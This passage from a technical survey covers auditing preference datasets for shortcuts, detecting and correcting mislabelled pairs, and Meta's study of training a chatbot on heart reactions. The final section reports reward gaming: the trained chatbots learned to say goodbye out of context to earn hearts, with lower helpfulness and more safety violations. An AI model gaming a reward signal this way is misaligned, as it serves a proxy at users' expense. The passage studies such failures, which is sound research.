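Across seven datasets, the features predicted preferences with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a preference model trained on the full text. The features therefore left about a third of the preference model's improvement over chance unexplained. That third might reflect subtle quality, an undiscovered shortcut or both.

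Reddit voters in SHP favoured anecdotes and encouragement over practical guidance by 10 percentage points, definitive answers without caveats by 8 and slang by 7. But annotators in HH-RLHF disliked jokes in place of advice. A developer who mixes the two datasets trains the model on contradictory labels.

In Chatbot Arena, refusing a request had the strongest effect of any feature, lowering an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Movva and colleagues confirmed that many of the losing refusals were proper ones that had lost to unsafe answers. They reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest and trained a new preference model. This raised accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2 from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing gives 25%) and left the other scores about the same.

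The descriptions need checking against the data. In one dataset, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 points, although three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. The examples suggested that these answers lost because sustainability was irrelevant to the questions. The method uses only the answers, so it can't detect irrelevance. Movva and colleagues also left out questions with objectively correct answers, partly because embeddings are unlikely to reveal whether an answer is right.

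Bhalla and colleagues audit the prompts as well as the answers. They apply sparse autoencoders to a language model's internal activations and group answer pairs that have similar prompts. This grouping can distinguish a dataset that rewards refusing dangerous requests from one that rewards refusing harmless ones. They also tested whether the audit predicts how training changes a model. Before training a model on a public preference dataset called Dolci, they measured how much more often each group of features appeared in preferred answers than in rejected ones. These differences explained 90% of the variation in how the model's answers later changed. They explained 58% for predictions about particular kinds of prompt, which might cover only 0.1% of the data. The audit also found pairs that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, and the trained model scored worse on safety.

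A language model can propose features directly. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) uses one to compress a preference dataset into a short list of written principles, which may expose annotators' biases. Movva and colleagues report that their method, which uses sparse autoencoders, found over 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences as Inverse Constitutional AI. On the upvoted stories in CreativePreferences, however, a method in which a language model proposes and tests hypotheses gave an AUC of 0.69, while features from two versions of a related autoencoder method gave 0.57 and 0.60.

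Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, have a language model write each suspected shortcut as a one-line program. They give the model the texts without their labels, and keep a shortcut only if it predicts the labels in one part of the data and again in another. To check whether a trained model uses the shortcut, they edit texts to remove the feature while keeping the meaning, and see whether the trained model's prediction changes.

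This last check matters because models trained on the same data can use different shortcuts. When Ravuru and Srivastava tested classifiers that decide whether one sentence contradicts another, BERT relied on nine of ten candidate shortcuts, but RoBERTa, a similar model, relied on only six. For classifiers of positive and negative reviews, none of the candidates passed, and correcting for them didn't improve results. Ravuru and Srivastava also found shortcuts in the preference pairs of RewardBench 2, but didn't test whether any preference model uses them.

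### Deciding what counts as a shortcut

By this stage a developer may have dozens of suspicious features. Spangher and colleagues had to decide what to do about each one because they were measuring how much of people's taste can be put into words. They compared a model built from written criteria with a full model that also read the text. If the full model did better because of a shortcut, the difference would look like taste that people can't put into words.

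They first run what they call channel tests, which examine what a feature measures. These include shuffling the words, checking how much of the feature's score can be explained by length and formatting, and looking for telltale strings of characters. A sound criterion can fail such a test. Shuffling a legal comment's words, for instance, doesn't hide whether it cites specific statutes.

Path tests then examine why a feature predicts the label. Suppose horror prompts attract both more first-person stories and more upvotes. First-person narration will predict upvotes across the whole site, but if it doesn't predict them among horror stories alone, the site-wide correlation was only due to genre. The comparison among jokes with the same footnote status works the same way.

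Statistics cannot determine whether genre or length is a legitimate part of what readers value, so in the final step a language model decides whether each feature reflects the quality of the work or the way the item was collected, selected or presented. A second model settles disagreements. Spangher and colleagues describe this decision as a judgment about the target, recorded in the audit so that others can challenge it.

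In the joke data, the statistical tests flagged only 6 of the 68 features on the final list of shortcuts. The other 62 are there because a language model reviewer judged them to be shortcuts. The reviewers sorted all 156 pairs of planted test features correctly in one set of checks, but in two rounds on another task both reviewers missed one. The audit ran only six of its 14 planned checks on every task.

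### Three ways to remove a shortcut

Spangher and colleagues choose a remedy according to how the shortcut appears in the data.

If a feature is present in more than 60% of items, the researchers stratify by it, training and testing only on comparisons between items at the same level of that feature. For example, long stories are compared only with other long stories, so length can't decide the result.

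If a feature is easy to delete, such as a signature or a bot's notice, the researchers remove it from every text. Sometimes they recreate the texts instead. For example, their transcripts of aired and cut television comedy sketches came from different sources, and a classifier could separate the two groups by transcription style with an AUC of 0.73. Transcribing all the recordings with the same software reduced the AUC to 0.55.

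**Residualise.** For everything else, they predict the model's score from the shortcuts alone and subtract the prediction:

corrected score = model's score − score predicted from the shortcuts.

Suppose one story scores 0.75 and another 0.70, but the first has the short paragraphs and frequent line breaks that usually go with high scores. If a model using only those features predicts 0.74 for the first story and 0.62 for the second, subtracting the predictions leaves corrected scores of 0.01 and 0.08, and the second story moves ahead. The researchers fit the model on one part of the data and apply it to another, so it can't memorise the scores it predicts.

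The table shows how residualising affected the full model on seven tasks. Subtracting an estimate also adds some noise, so the last column gives the drop when the researchers shuffled the shortcuts between items.

| Predicted outcome | Shortcuts | AUC before | AUC after | Drop with shuffled shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upvotes for short stories on Reddit | 70 | 0.792 | 0.737 | 0.008 |
| Upvotes for jokes | 58 | 0.747 | 0.641 | 0.004 |
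| Citations of research papers | 57 | 0.884 | 0.773 | 0.029 |
| Acceptance of papers at ICLR | 43 | 0.777 | 0.654 | 0.008 |
| Votes for mathematics answers | 36 | 0.654 | 0.578 | −0.003 |
| News coverage of press releases | 23 | 0.774 | 0.729 | 0.034 |
| Finalists in a cartoon caption contest | 38 | 0.612 | 0.521 | 0.008 |

For upvoted stories, the AUC fell from 0.79 and levelled off between 0.73 and 0.74 as the last few shortcuts were removed. The model lost about a fifth of its advantage over guessing. It lost over two-fifths of that advantage for jokes and almost all of it for the caption contest. Most of the small drop for press releases could be noise from the correction itself.

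The ICLR result is a particular problem for anyone who uses acceptance as a label for quality. The 43 shortcuts, which include errors in English and a link to published code, predicted acceptance with an AUC of 0.69, compared with 0.67 for the written quality criteria.

Residualising can also leave part of a shortcut in the scores, because the subtraction assumes a linear relationship. In seven of 13 tasks, more flexible models could still detect the shortcuts in the corrected scores, although correcting for this lowered the AUC by at most 0.021. Removing a feature from inside the network is harder. In one test, erasing a concept from a model's internal activations stopped a linear classifier from detecting it, but a small neural network still detected it with an AUC of 0.96.

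Since residualising changes the score and not the model, a developer who uses the preference model to train a chatbot has to apply the correction to every new answer. Bhalla and colleagues test a similar correction during training, which they call reward shaping:

corrected reward = r − λs,

where s measures how strongly an answer shows the unwanted feature and λ sets the size of the penalty. In their experiments on excessive formatting, this was among the most reliable of five remedies and generally preserved accuracy. Bharadwaj and colleagues instead add training pairs in which the edited answer, with its extra jargon or padding, is the rejected one. This reduced their preference models' average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%, so most of the problem remained.

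### When the shortcut is part of the preference

All these remedies can change what the model is trained to predict. A longer story may be better because it has room to develop its characters, and some readers prefer horror. A model trained only on comparisons between stories of the same length and genre can't learn either preference. Subtracting a prediction based on length also removes any quality that tends to come with length.

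Spangher and colleagues accept that their corrected model predicts what readers choose once length or genre is fixed, rather than what they choose overall. They argue that without the correction, a shortcut could explain the reported gap between the full model and the written criteria, and they note that controlling for such features is common practice in text analysis. Because the correction also removes some real quality, they treat the corrected AUC as a lower bound on how well the full model captures taste.

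That correction suits research that needs a cautious estimate, but even there it has a drawback. In ten of 13 tasks, the corrected full model did no better than the model built from written criteria. Spangher and colleagues consider those results uninformative because the correction was so severe, but that means the results don't support the claim of unspoken taste either.

A developer building a preference model has less use for a lower bound. If the correction goes too far, the model stops rewarding things that people want, and a chatbot trained against it will stop providing them. Some of the features on the list for stories, such as dialogue punctuation and short, fragmented paragraphs, could easily affect how much someone enjoys a story. The refusals in Chatbot Arena raise the opposite problem, since visitors did prefer the unsafe answers, and reversing those labels replaced their preference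 with the developer's.

The edited pairs of Bharadwaj and colleagues can help decide some of these cases, because people can say directly whether they prefer an answer with or without a list. Spangher and colleagues avoid rewriting in their audit because, they argue, nobody can check whether a rewrite has preserved qualities that nobody can name. This objection is strong for the voice of a short story but much weaker for bullet points in a factual answer.

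Where edited pairs won't work, a developer can train one preference model with the correction and one without, and compare them on the gold set. Only the pairs where the two models disagree affect the comparison, so it makes sense to collect human judgments for those pairs.

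## Finding wrong labels and training despite them

Even in a dataset without shortcuts, some pairs will have the better answer marked as the worse one. Developers can't recheck millions of pairs by hand, so they use detectors to flag labels that conflict with other evidence. That evidence can come from other preference models, a model trained on the same labels, or a small set of trusted pairs. Its source largely determines which errors a detector can find.

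### Disagreement among models

One way to find wrong labels is to train several preference models on the same dataset with different random seeds. For each pair, the developer subtracts the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's and averages the result over the models. A negative average means the models on average scored the rejected answer higher. Averaging reduces the effect of random differences between training runs, but it can't remove an error that every model has learned from the labels.

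A committee of models that other people trained on other data is more independent than one trained on the dataset being cleaned. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared both approaches among 13 ways of cleaning preference data. The first used six public preference models and marked a label as wrong if more than half of them disagreed with it. The second used eight models trained on the dataset itself and marked the 10–40% of pairs with the lowest average gaps. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* that training and maintaining several large models takes a lot of computation and memory.

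Yeh and Li then trained a chatbot with DPO on each cleaned dataset and had a separate preference model score its answers.

| Dataset | No cleaning | Committee, pairs deleted | Committee, labels flipped | Same-data models, pairs deleted | Same-data models, labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 | 6.33 | 5.25 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 | 3.89 | 4.11 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 | 6.48 | 6.13 |
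| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 | 6.53 | 5.21 |

Deleting the pairs flagged by the committee improved results on all four datasets. Part of the gain may be due to the scoring model and the committee tending to rate similar responses highly. GPT-4o also compared the chatbots, and the one trained on the committee's cleaned data won or tied 65–77% of the time. Because ties count, equally good chatbots would also exceed 50%. Yeh and Li had no correct labels to check against, so they couldn't measure how many of the deleted labels were wrong.

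### Confident learning

Confident learning needs only the dataset and one kind of model. Suppose each answer has the label "good" or "bad". The method has three steps:

1. Train a model on part of the data and predict the labels of the rest, rotating the parts until every answer has a prediction from a model that never saw its label.
2. For each label, average the predicted probability of that label over the answers that carry it. This average is the label's threshold.
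3. Flag an answer if the predicted probability of the other label reaches that label's threshold.

If the thresholds are 0.7 for "good" and 0.6 for "bad", the method flags an answer labelled "good" that has a 0.65 chance of being bad, but not an answer labelled "bad" that has a 0.65 chance of being good. Separate thresholds allow for a model that is generally more confident about one label than the other. The method assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the correct label, not on the content of the answer.

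*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the error rates of five public datasets using Cleanlab, a software library for confident learning. Cleanlab flagged 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% of HelpSteer, 6.1% of UltraFeedback, 39.0% of HH-RLHF and 47.8% of SHP, the set of Reddit votes.

The last two figures are probably far too high as estimates of wrong labels. The count for HH-RLHF covers 321,600 items, nearly twice the number of pairs in the dataset, so Pan and colleagues apparently labelled each answer separately. A good answer that lost to an excellent one would then count as "bad", and Cleanlab could flag it even though the original comparison was right. A human check in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gave a much lower figure. People examined 100 random pairs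 from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and judged 13 labels wrong, 69 right and 18 pairs tied.

### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how the loss on a set of trusted pairs would change if one training pair counted for slightly more. Retraining the model without each pair in turn would be more direct, but 15,000 pairs would take 15,000 training runs. The estimate uses gradients, which record how a loss changes as each of the model's parameters rises:

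influence of pair i = −g · H⁻¹ gᵢ.

Here g is the gradient of the loss on the trusted pairs, gᵢ is the gradient for training pair i, and H is the Hessian, which describes how the gradient of the training loss changes as the parameters change. Training moves the parameters against the gradient, so if g and gᵢ point the same way, learning from pair i lowers the loss on the trusted pairs and its influence is negative. The influence is positive, and the label suspect, when they point in opposite directions. In a model with one parameter, g = 0.5, gᵢ = −0.4 and H = 2 give an influence of +0.1, so removing the pair from n training pairs would lower the loss on the trusted pairs by about 0.1 / n.

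The formula assumes a smooth loss with a single lowest point, which large networks don't have. H is also far too big to calculate exactly, so Min and colleagues approximate it and compress each gradient from 42 million numbers to about 65,000. For 100,000 pairs, the compression took 11 hours and the influence calculation took 92 seconds.

To test the method on systematic errors, they flipped 6.6% of the labels in 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF to favour longer answers. Their trusted set contained only pairs in which the better answer was also concise. The influence scores separated flipped labels from the others with an AUC of 0.80, compared with about 0.6 for detectors based on a model's confidence or on distance from the trusted pairs. For flips that favoured flattering answers, the AUC was 0.71. As few as 50 trusted pairs were enough, but they had to resemble the training data. With trusted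 pairs from another dataset, HelpSteer2, the AUC was only 0.62.

A detector with an AUC of 0.80 still raises many false alarms when errors are rare. It might catch 56% of the flipped labels while also flagging 15% of the correct ones. Here, it would flag about 550 flipped labels and 2,100 correct ones.

Flags on the most suspicious pairs are more reliable. When people checked the 100 original HH-RLHF pairs with the highest influence scores, they judged 47 labels wrong, 38 right and 15 pairs tied. Some of the 38 correct labels may have been flagged because of the choice of trusted pairs. If the shorter answer wins in every trusted pair, any pair in which a longer answer won will look suspicious, even if the extra length was useful.

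### Deleting or flipping

Flipping a suspect label keeps the pair and corrects the label if the detector was right, but creates an error if the detector was wrong. For the 100 pairs above, flipping would correct 47 labels and make 38 others wrong, a small improvement. For the larger group, it would correct about 550 and make 2,100 wrong.

Older results favour flipping suspect labels. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports a better preference model after flipping the 20% of pairs with the lowest average score gaps across several models. *RLTHF* (2025) flipped the labels that a preference model contradicted (25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of a dataset of summaries), and DPO then produced better models than it did with the original labels. In Yeh and Li's tests, however, flipping the labels that models trained on the same data flagged as wrong lowered the chatbot's score on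 three of the four datasets, and deletion usually did better.

They read 50 of the pairs that the committee had marked in HelpSteer2 and found a likely reason. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no information about the products. The answers were generic or invented, so ranking either one above the other didn't teach the model much. Deleting these pairs removes the problem, but flipping their labels still leaves the model training on uninformative comparisons.

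### Softer labels and lower weights

A developer can also keep every pair and limit the effect of a label that might be wrong. Label smoothing uses the same loss as the soft labels for forum votes, but assumes that every label has the same probability e of being wrong. With e = 0.2, training stops widening the gap between a pair's scores once it reaches 1.39.

Label smoothing softens correct labels as much as wrong ones. Luo and colleagues' reliability-weighted DPO gives full weight to labels that match the model's predictions and adjusts only those that contradict them. When 10–30% of the labels were flipped, judges preferred answers from a model trained this way to answers from one trained with ordinary DPO on the unflipped labels.

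Luo and colleagues also prove that, with one label per pair, their method can identify a flipped label only if the true gap between the answers exceeds a threshold that grows with the logarithm of the number of pairs, n. The reason, roughly, is that under the Bradley–Terry model, an answer that is worse by a large gap m still wins with a probability of about e^(−m). Among n such pairs, the worse answer will win about n · e^(−m) times without any labeling error, and this number falls below one only when m exceeds ln n. For smaller gaps, an unexpected label may be a real win for the worse answer or an error, and a single label isn't enough to tell which.

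### Losses built for noise

If the flip rate e is known and is the same for every pair, a developer can correct the loss exactly, on average:

corrected loss = ((1 − e) · L(observed) − e · L(flipped)) / (1 − 2e),

where L(observed) is the ordinary loss with the recorded label and L(flipped) is the loss with the opposite one.

To see why, let C be the loss with the correct label and W the loss with the wrong one. The recorded label is correct with probability 1 − e, so on average

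- L(observed) equals (1 − e)C + eW;
- L(flipped) equals (1 − e)W + eC.

Putting these into the top of the fraction gives

(1 − e)²C + e(1 − e)W − e(1 − e)W − e²C = ((1 − e)² − e²)C = (1 − 2e)C.

The terms in W cancel, and dividing by 1 − 2e leaves C, the loss on clean labels. For example, if e = 0.2 and a model scores the better answer 2 points higher, then C = 0.13 and W = 2.13. The corrected loss is −0.54 if the label is right and 2.79 if it is wrong. Their average, weighted by 0.8 and 0.2, is 0.13, which equals C.

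The formula can give negative values, and with the Bradley–Terry loss it has no lower limit. In that case it simplifies to L(observed) − e · m / (1 − 2e), where m is the model's score gap in favour of the answer marked as better. A network large enough to memorise the labels can therefore keep reducing the loss by widening the gaps, including those on wrong labels.

Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, propose losses that don't require the flip rate. A loss ℓ is symmetric if ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) always equals the same constant, K. With a share e of the labels flipped, its average is

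(1 − e)ℓ(m) + eℓ(−m) = (1 − 2e)ℓ(m) + eK.

For any error rate e below one half, the scores that minimise the loss on the noisy labels also minimise the loss on clean labels. The sigmoid loss, 1 / (1 + exp(m)), is symmetric in this way, where exp(m) is 2.718 to the power m. A wrong label can never add more than 1 to it, whereas the ordinary loss grows without limit. However, a symmetric loss recovers only the order of the answers, not the sizes of the gaps between their scores.

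Nishimori and colleagues flipped random labels in two datasets and trained a 3-billion-parameter chatbot with DPO and several alternatives. The table shows how often GPT-4o-mini preferred the chatbot's answers to reference answers.

| Loss | HH-RLHF, none flipped | HH-RLHF, 40% flipped | UltraFeedback, none flipped | UltraFeedback, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 84.5% | 79.6% | 60.3% | 55.5% |
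| Smoothed | 84.3% | 79.7% | 60.2% | 54.4% |
| Corrected, with the true flip rate | 84.4% | 79.7% | 60.4% | 55.2% |
| Sigmoid | 85.8% | 82.1% | 63.3% | 60.7% |

The corrected loss made no difference, even when it used the true flip rate. Random flips leave the order of the answers intact, so the correction may have had little to repair. The sigmoid loss did better, but it already had much of its lead on UltraFeedback before the researchers flipped any labels. Either the original labels contained errors or the loss suits DPO for some other reason.

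Nishimori and colleagues motivate their work with the example of an annotator who prefers GPT-4's answers to an older model's regardless of quality. Their guarantee doesn't cover that annotator, because it requires every error rate to be below one half and independent of the answers' content. They leave errors that depend on content to future work.

### PLC-DPO

Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, decide during training whether to follow each label, reverse it or treat the pair as a tie. DPO already calculates a margin m, which measures how much training has raised the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. PLC-DPO subtracts the recent average margin and divides by the recent standard deviation to get z. It then gives each option a score:

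- follow: a + z / τ
- reverse: b − z / τ
- tie: c − |z| / τ′

The constants a, b and c set the starting preference for each option, and τ and τ′ control how much the margin matters. A softmax turns the three scores into weights that sum to 1. If the constants are equal and both τ and τ′ are 1, a pair with z = −2 gets weights of 0.02, 0.96 and 0.02, so training mostly reverses the label. The tie option discourages a large gap in either direction. Training starts with ordinary DPO and later applies the correction most strongly to pairs where one option clearly dominates.

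Because z compares a pair with the average, a correct label that the model agrees with only weakly can have a negative z and look like an error. When the researchers flipped 5% of the labels, the average weight on reversal was 0.265, much too high to treat as an error rate. The average weight rose to 0.470 when they flipped 30%. When they flipped 20%, the reversal weight identified the flipped labels with an AUC of 0.73.

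Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and test, PLC-DPO beat ordinary DPO in an average of 60.5% of comparisons, and the next-best method did so in 55.5%. A public preference model judged these comparisons. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged a smaller set, PLC-DPO's win rate was 61.3% on 80 questions and 56.8% on another 200, compared with 55.0% and 56.5% for ROPO, the earlier method of Liang and colleagues. Reversal accounted for most of the benefit. In one set of tests, removing it lowered the average win rate from 59.0% to 51.6%, while removing the tie option lowered it only to 57.6%.

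### Optimal transport

Pan and colleagues use a different kind of evidence, the labels of similar answers. Optimal transport is a mathematical method for matching one collection of items to another at the lowest total cost. Their version, SelectiveRM, matches labelled answers to the preference model's predictions. The cost of matching answer i to the prediction for answer j is

cost = (distance between the texts)² + loss(label of i, prediction for j),

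where the distance is between the answers' embeddings. A match is cheap when the texts are similar and the label fits the prediction. If an answer labelled "bad" resembles many that the model predicts to be good, every match for it is expensive.

SelectiveRM matches only a share κ of the data, whereas ordinary optimal transport has to match all of it. It leaves out the part that matches worst, trains on the rest, and repeats. Pan and colleagues set κ to 1 minus Cleanlab's estimate of the error rate, so an inflated estimate makes the method discard good data. With the estimate for SHP, it would leave out almost half of the votes.

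Pan and colleagues tested SelectiveRM on HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF after flipping 20% of the training labels. It explained 31%, 46% and 77% of the variation in the correct labels, respectively, compared with 9%, 40% and 64% for ordinary training and 28%, 46% and 75% for the best alternative. Most of the gain over ordinary training came from leaving data out, since a version that ignored the similarity of the texts did nearly as well. They chose these datasets because Cleanlab had flagged few of the labels in them, so the tests didn't include SHP, the only one of the five datasets with mined labels.

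### What random errors cost

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured the damage from two kinds of label noise. It used HelpSteer2, where labels run from −3 (the first answer is much worse) to +3 (much better). "Random" noise replaces a label with one of the seven levels at random. "Shift" noise moves it one level up or down. The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench.

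| Share of labels altered | Random noise | Shift noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 0.843 |
| 25% | 0.804 | 0.828 |
| 50% | 0.757 | 0.829 |
| 75% | 0.722 | 0.808 |
| 100% | 0.532 | 0.846 |

Random noise at 25% reverses only about 11% of the preferences, fewer than flipping 25% of the labels would, because only three of the seven levels favour the other answer. According to the main text, performance at 25% noise matches the clean baseline. This is true on another test, RM-Bench, but not on RewardBench, where performance drops by 0.039. That drop is hard to interpret because the shift results vary by almost as much with no clear trend.

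At worst, shift noise turns a slight preference into a tie or a tie into a slight preference, and it never reverses a preference. Each label is equally likely to move up or down, so the errors tend to cancel, although Afsharrad and colleagues call the noise systematic. Good results under shift noise therefore don't show that a model can withstand bias.

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found no effect on preference models until 30–40% of the labels had been flipped. Nishimori and colleagues' ordinary DPO models lost about five points with 40% of labels flipped, much less than the finding that Liang and colleagues cite would suggest. The harm evidently depends on the data and the training method, but preference models can tolerate a lot of random error.

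### When the majority is wrong

Most of these experiments flip labels at random, while mined labels tend to err in a consistent direction. Suppose 1,000 comparisons from a forum each pair a joke with a more helpful answer, and voters prefer the joke in 700 of them. A model trained on these votes learns that jokes usually win. A detector based on that model will flag the 300 comparisons in which the helpful answer won, although those labels are correct. Deleting or flipping them leaves a dataset in which the joke always wins.

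Training several models on the same votes doesn't help, because they all learn to prefer jokes. Confident learning also uses predictions learned from those votes. SelectiveRM would tend to leave out the 300 pairs because they conflict with the labels of similar answers, and PLC-DPO would tend to reverse them. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail when errors resemble a consistent pattern. Cho, Ahn and Yun give a similar warning about errors shared by the model in training and the model it started from.

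Outside evidence can break this circle. If the trusted pairs include cases where a helpful answer should beat a joke, influence functions will flag the 700 wrong labels as suspect. A committee trained on other data may flag them too. In *WorldPM*, for example, filtering with an outside model greatly improved the Quora votes. But such a committee also has its own biases.

Even the length test by Min and colleagues was easier than many real cases, because only 6.6% of the labels had been altered and the rest still trained the model against the error. A developer who suspects a bias can run a harder test by flipping labels to favour it until the flipped labels outnumber the correct ones, then checking which pairs the detector flags.

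## Rewarding a chatbot for heart reactions

Flawed labels do the most harm when a developer trains a policy against them, because the policy shifts towards whatever the preference model overrates. Companies seldom publish results from this stage. Meta did, for versions of its Meta AI chatbot that it rewarded for answers likely to receive a heart. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, give figures for each step, from choosing the signal to testing the chatbots on live users. (OpenAI used a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down in an April 2025 update to ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*.)

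### Choosing hearts

Users of Meta AI can hold a finger on an answer and select a heart. Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was plentiful enough to train on, clearly positive or negative, and linked to long-term satisfaction. Users give hearts to only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages, but it sends so many that this is enough.

The researchers measured satisfaction by checking whether new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. Users whose share of hearted answers on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 1.08 times the odds of staying. The figure was 1.05 for thumbs-up and 0.93 for thumbs-down. If half of users would otherwise stay, an odds ratio of 1.08 raises that to 51.9%.

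This link is weak, since 10 points is a hundred times the average rate of heart reactions. The regression controlled for factors such as how many prompts people sent on their first day, but probably not for how much they already liked chatbots. An enthusiast may give hearts and keep coming back without either causing the other.

### From hearts to a preference model

The training set had a million examples, each with up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest prompt and the chatbot's answer. Each example was labeled 1 for a heart or 0 for none. Han and colleagues raised the share of examples with hearts to 10%, then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to predict the probability of a heart. The loss was the same as ImplicitRM's, except that every missing heart counted as a 0.

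Raising the share of hearts from 0.1% to 10% multiplies the predicted odds of a heart by about 111, so a message with a 0.1% chance of a heart gets a prediction of about 10%. The factor is the same for every message, so it doesn't change their ranking.

A user normally sees only one answer, so hearts don't come as comparisons between two answers. To measure the effect of this, the team took Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and kept one random answer from each pair, labelled 1 if people had preferred it and 0 if not. A model trained on these single labels predicted the original preferences about 3% less accurately than one trained on full pairs, and the gap narrowed with more data. Real hearts are harder to learn from because a missing heart usually means only that the user pressed nothing. In the experiment, by contrast, every label came from someone who had compared two answers, and about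 half the labels were positive.

### Predicting hearts before optimisation

On 5,000 later conversations, the preference model separated hearted from unhearted messages with an AUC of 0.85. Some of that performance may come from what the user wrote rather than from the chatbot's answer, since a user who has just written "thank you, goodnight" may leave a heart whatever the chatbot says next.

A second test avoids this problem by holding the prompts constant. Ten earlier versions of the chatbot answered the same 10,000 prompts, and the team compared each version's average predicted score with the change in how often live users gave it heart reactions. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten versions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, but even the low end is good. The scores correlated only weakly with response length (0.10).

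Han and colleagues conclude that Meta could use the score to block releases that would lower the rate of heart reactions, provided it also checked helpfulness, accuracy and safety separately. However, nobody had trained any of the ten versions to earn hearts.

### Optimising for hearts

The team then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter chatbot. All three had a reward for helpfulness with a weight of 0.7 and one for safety with a weight of 0.3, both from preference models trained on annotators' comparisons. The heart reward had a weight of 0 in the baseline, 0.1 in the "moderate" version and 0.3 in the "aggressive" one. For each prompt the chatbot wrote four answers, and training moved it towards the highest-scoring one, with a KL penalty for straying from the original model. (KL divergence measures how far the probabilities of the chatbot's answers have moved.)

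Each preference model had its own prompts, so the helpfulness model didn't score answers to the heart reward's prompts, which came from real conversations.

Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

| Measure | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average predicted heart score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Hearts per million prompts, approximately | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
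| Change in live heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Harmless requests refused | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise amounts to only 280 extra hearts per million prompts, or 0.028 percentage points. If the link with retention were causal, an increase of that size would raise a user's odds of staying by about 0.02%.

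Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero point, so the gaps between scores are more informative. If the published averages are on the preference model's original scale, a gap of 0.07 means that the model would prefer a typical baseline answer to a moderate one about 52% of the time. For the aggressive version, the gap is 0.25 and the figure is about 56%, which is a real loss but a smaller one than 16% suggests.

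### How certain are the gains?

Han and colleagues tested the results as if each prompt were an independent coin toss with a small chance of a heart. For rare events the variance of a count is roughly the count itself, so with a million prompts per version the test comes down to

z = (h₁ − h₀) / √(h₁ + h₀),

where h₁ and h₀ are the numbers of hearts. The moderate version gives 97 / √2,097 = 2.1, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time if the two versions were equally good. The aggressive version gives 280 / √2,280 = 5.9, with a probability of about four in a billion. The 95% confidence intervals are 7 to 187 extra hearts for the moderate version and 187 to 374 for the aggressive one.

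But Meta randomised users, and one user sends many prompts. Some people leave hearts often and most never do. Suppose everyone who leaves hearts leaves exactly two. A thousand hearts then represent only 500 independent decisions, the variance doubles, and the two z values drop to 1.5 and 4.1. The moderate result is no longer significant at the usual 5% level. A 17% increase in variance would be enough to make it lose significance, while the aggressive result would remain significant until the variance was about nine times as large.

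An increase of that size is possible. Bakshy and Eckles (2013), in *Uncertainty in Online Experiments with Dependent Data*, ran mock experiments on Facebook data in which both groups had received the same treatment. After two weeks of search data, an analysis that treated every observation as independent found a "significant" difference nearly half the time, instead of the expected 5%. That error rate implies a true standard error about 2.9 times the calculated one, which would reduce the aggressive version's z to about 2.0. Hearts may cluster less than clicks on search results, but we can't tell from the published figures.

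Resampling whole users gave Bakshy and Eckles the right error rate. Dubarry (2015), in *Confidence intervals for AB-test*, reached the same conclusion with data from the advertising company Criteo. A quicker correction is the delta method, which *Applying the Delta method in metric analytics* (2018) explains for experiments of this kind. For each user i, let

dᵢ = hᵢ − p · nᵢ,

where nᵢ is the number of prompts the user sent, hᵢ the number of hearts they left, and p the overall heart rate. The standard error of p is then √(Σ dᵢ²) / Σ nᵢ. If every user sent just one prompt, this would equal the ordinary formula. A user who leaves ten hearts adds about a hundred to the sum, whereas ten users with one heart each add about ten in total. In a later report on its character chatbots, *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), Meta averages one of its main engagement measures over users, which avoids the problem.

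### How the chatbot learned to say goodbye

In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. Users often left a heart when they ended a conversation, perhaps to thank the chatbot. The preference model therefore gave farewells high scores, and the trained chatbots produced more of them.

Both trained versions sometimes said goodbye when the user wasn't ending the conversation. The moderate one answered a user's greeting by saying that it had been nice chatting and wishing them a wonderful day. When another user typed gibberish, the aggressive version repeatedly said goodbye. Han and colleagues saw no such repetition from the moderate version, although its use of "bye" had nearly tripled. Both versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions (such as "How can I help you further?") as the baseline.

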